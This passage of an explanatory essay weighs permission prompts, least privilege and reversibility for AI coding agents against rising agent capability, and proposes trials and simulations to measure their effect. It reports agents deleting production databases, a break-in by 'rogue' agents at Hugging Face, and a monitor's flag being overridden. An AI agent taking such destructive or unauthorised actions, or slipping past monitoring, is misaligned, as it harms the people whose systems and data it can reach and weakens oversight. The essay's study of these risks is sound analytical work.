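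Trusting agents more because they have improved isn't complacent, and requiring approval for every search command would waste effort. But an agent that is reliable at single steps can still make mistakes over a whole session. If each command has a 99.9% chance of being right, a session of 300 commands has about a 26% chance of including at least one bad one. At 99.99%, the chance is 3%. Whether a bad command matters depends on what it can reach, and reviewing the changes afterwards doesn't restore a deleted database.

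*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) found that reliability had risen much more slowly than ability. Across models released over 24 months, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and barely at all on GAIA, a test of general assistants. One reason is that succeeding at least once is much easier than succeeding every time. An agent that completes a task in 90% of attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries, but it will succeed in all ten only 35% of the time. The study also found that a model whose stated confidence is accurate on average may still fail to recognise which tasks it will get wrong. Later models have shown more restraint in tests, so the gap between ability and reliability may have narrowed.

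### Limiting what agents can do

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would look for the explanation in the limits around an agent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they accept that AI systems will keep getting more capable, but they separate what a system can do from the power people give it. They argue that loss of control needs both, and they would limit the power. Their tools include least privilege, automatic cut-offs when a system crosses a safety threshold, and designs that make changes reversible.

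They expected little from requiring approval for every action, arguing that people would either approve without checking or switch to a less safe product that doesn't ask. Claude Code's users have since behaved in similar ways, accepting 97% of prompts and seeing none in a quarter of sessions. On this view, the spread of skip-permissions mode is unsurprising, and little is lost by it if credentials are narrow and actions are reversible.

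That condition often fails. PocketOS's token could delete the production database, and the backups were on the same volume. The 2025 essay predicted that market forces would push firms towards control, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, concede that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as hacking.

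They still hold that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. They also describe the summer's "rogue" agents as "far from causing serious harm" and bad at hiding their tracks. They take this as support for what they call the continuity hypothesis, that trouble becomes visible while it is still small, so society has time to react. But the agents at Hugging Face were closer to being able to cause serious harm than to having it as a goal.

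Rehberger fears that people will relax because nothing terrible has happened, while Kapoor and Narayanan observe that small harms have provoked a fierce reaction. Both can be right, because mishaps that make the news lead to repairs, while a thousand uneventful sessions lead to none and leave the developer a little less careful. Railway added a delay to its deletions after the PocketOS mishap, for example, and Anthropic cut its internal tests off from the live internet in October. If that is how it works, people are in more danger during a long run without accidents than when small, visible ones keep prompting repairs.

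Verma (2026) objects to the containment view in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, arguing that detection has not kept up with what agents can do, and that nobody can contain what they can't see. OpenAI's experience supports this, since its staff let the test continue after a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity. The objection also applies to the quiet record, because a firm that can't tell when its agents have crossed a boundary can't report it. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) criticises Narayanan and Kapoor more broadly, arguing that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. It also calls for urgent progress on alignment, meaning training models to have the right goals, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan think extra effort is better spent on control.

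Others think the fear itself is misplaced. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) says the word "rogue" unhelpfully treats software as a person, which makes good headlines but hides the real issues. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), by Archer with Nobel Suhendra, argues on philosophical grounds that a truly general intelligence would step back when events made its instructions absurd and ask what the person really wanted. It argues that language models can't do this and instead continue whatever plan the context has already started, so incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in show the limits of their abilities, not a hostile will.

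If that is correct, it removes one reason for alarm. But an agent that can't question its plan is careless in the sense used here, and carelessness raises the rate of harmful attempts. The agent that emptied a live database because a tool needed a "shadow" copy had no hostile intent either. Archer and Suhendra agree that such systems still pose risks, so their argument is about why agents do damage and leaves open how much they could do.

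### The comparison that would settle it

The decisive evidence would be matched sessions with and without prompts, in which agents have the same tasks, the same access and the same backups. The quantity to measure is

effect of prompts = Pr[loss | do(prompts off)] − Pr[loss | do(prompts on)]

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the mode and the user doesn't choose it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* uses the same formula to measure the effect of a hazard, such as a test suite that shares the live database. Applied to prompts, it would get rid of the problem that people skip them on hobby projects or on their longest jobs.

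Anthropic has come closest to having the data needed to test the two explanations. When it graded flagged sessions for serious unrequested harm, it compared manual approval with auto mode but published no figure for sessions with no checks. Adding that group would be easy, though users would still have chosen their own mode, so the comparison wouldn't be randomized.

The August change of default offers a better opportunity, because it reached individual and team plans first, while enterprise customers and people using Claude through cloud platforms still had to opt in. Anthropic planned to change the default for those customers about a month later. In the meantime, it could have compared how the rate of serious harm changed in the two groups. The comparison would have the advantage that the company, rather than the user, made the switch. But the two groups do different work, and the comparison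 would measure a classifier against people answering prompts rather than against no permission control.

A randomised trial would need many sessions. Suppose, hypothetically, that one session in 10,000 with prompts ends in serious harm. If people stop 60% of harmful attempts, the rate without prompts would be 2.5 times as high, and a trial would need about 120,000 sessions in each group to detect the difference reliably. If they stop only 13.6%, it would need nearly 7 million in each. Only a large vendor could run that trial, and it would have to persuade users to accept being in the riskier group, which is a fair reason not to run it on live systems.

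Simulation avoids that problem and can also cover disasters that are too rare for any trial. Researchers could build copies of a large firm's systems with fake data and run the same long jobs on them many times, changing only the prompts, credentials, backups or model each time. The worst loss in each set of runs matters more than the average, which would hide a rare disaster. If the worst loss grows sharply when the researchers widen the credentials, limited access was keeping it small. If it grows when they remove the backups, the ability to recover was keeping it small. If it stays small until they put in a stronger model with the same credentials and backups, the earlier agents were too weak to cause a larger loss.
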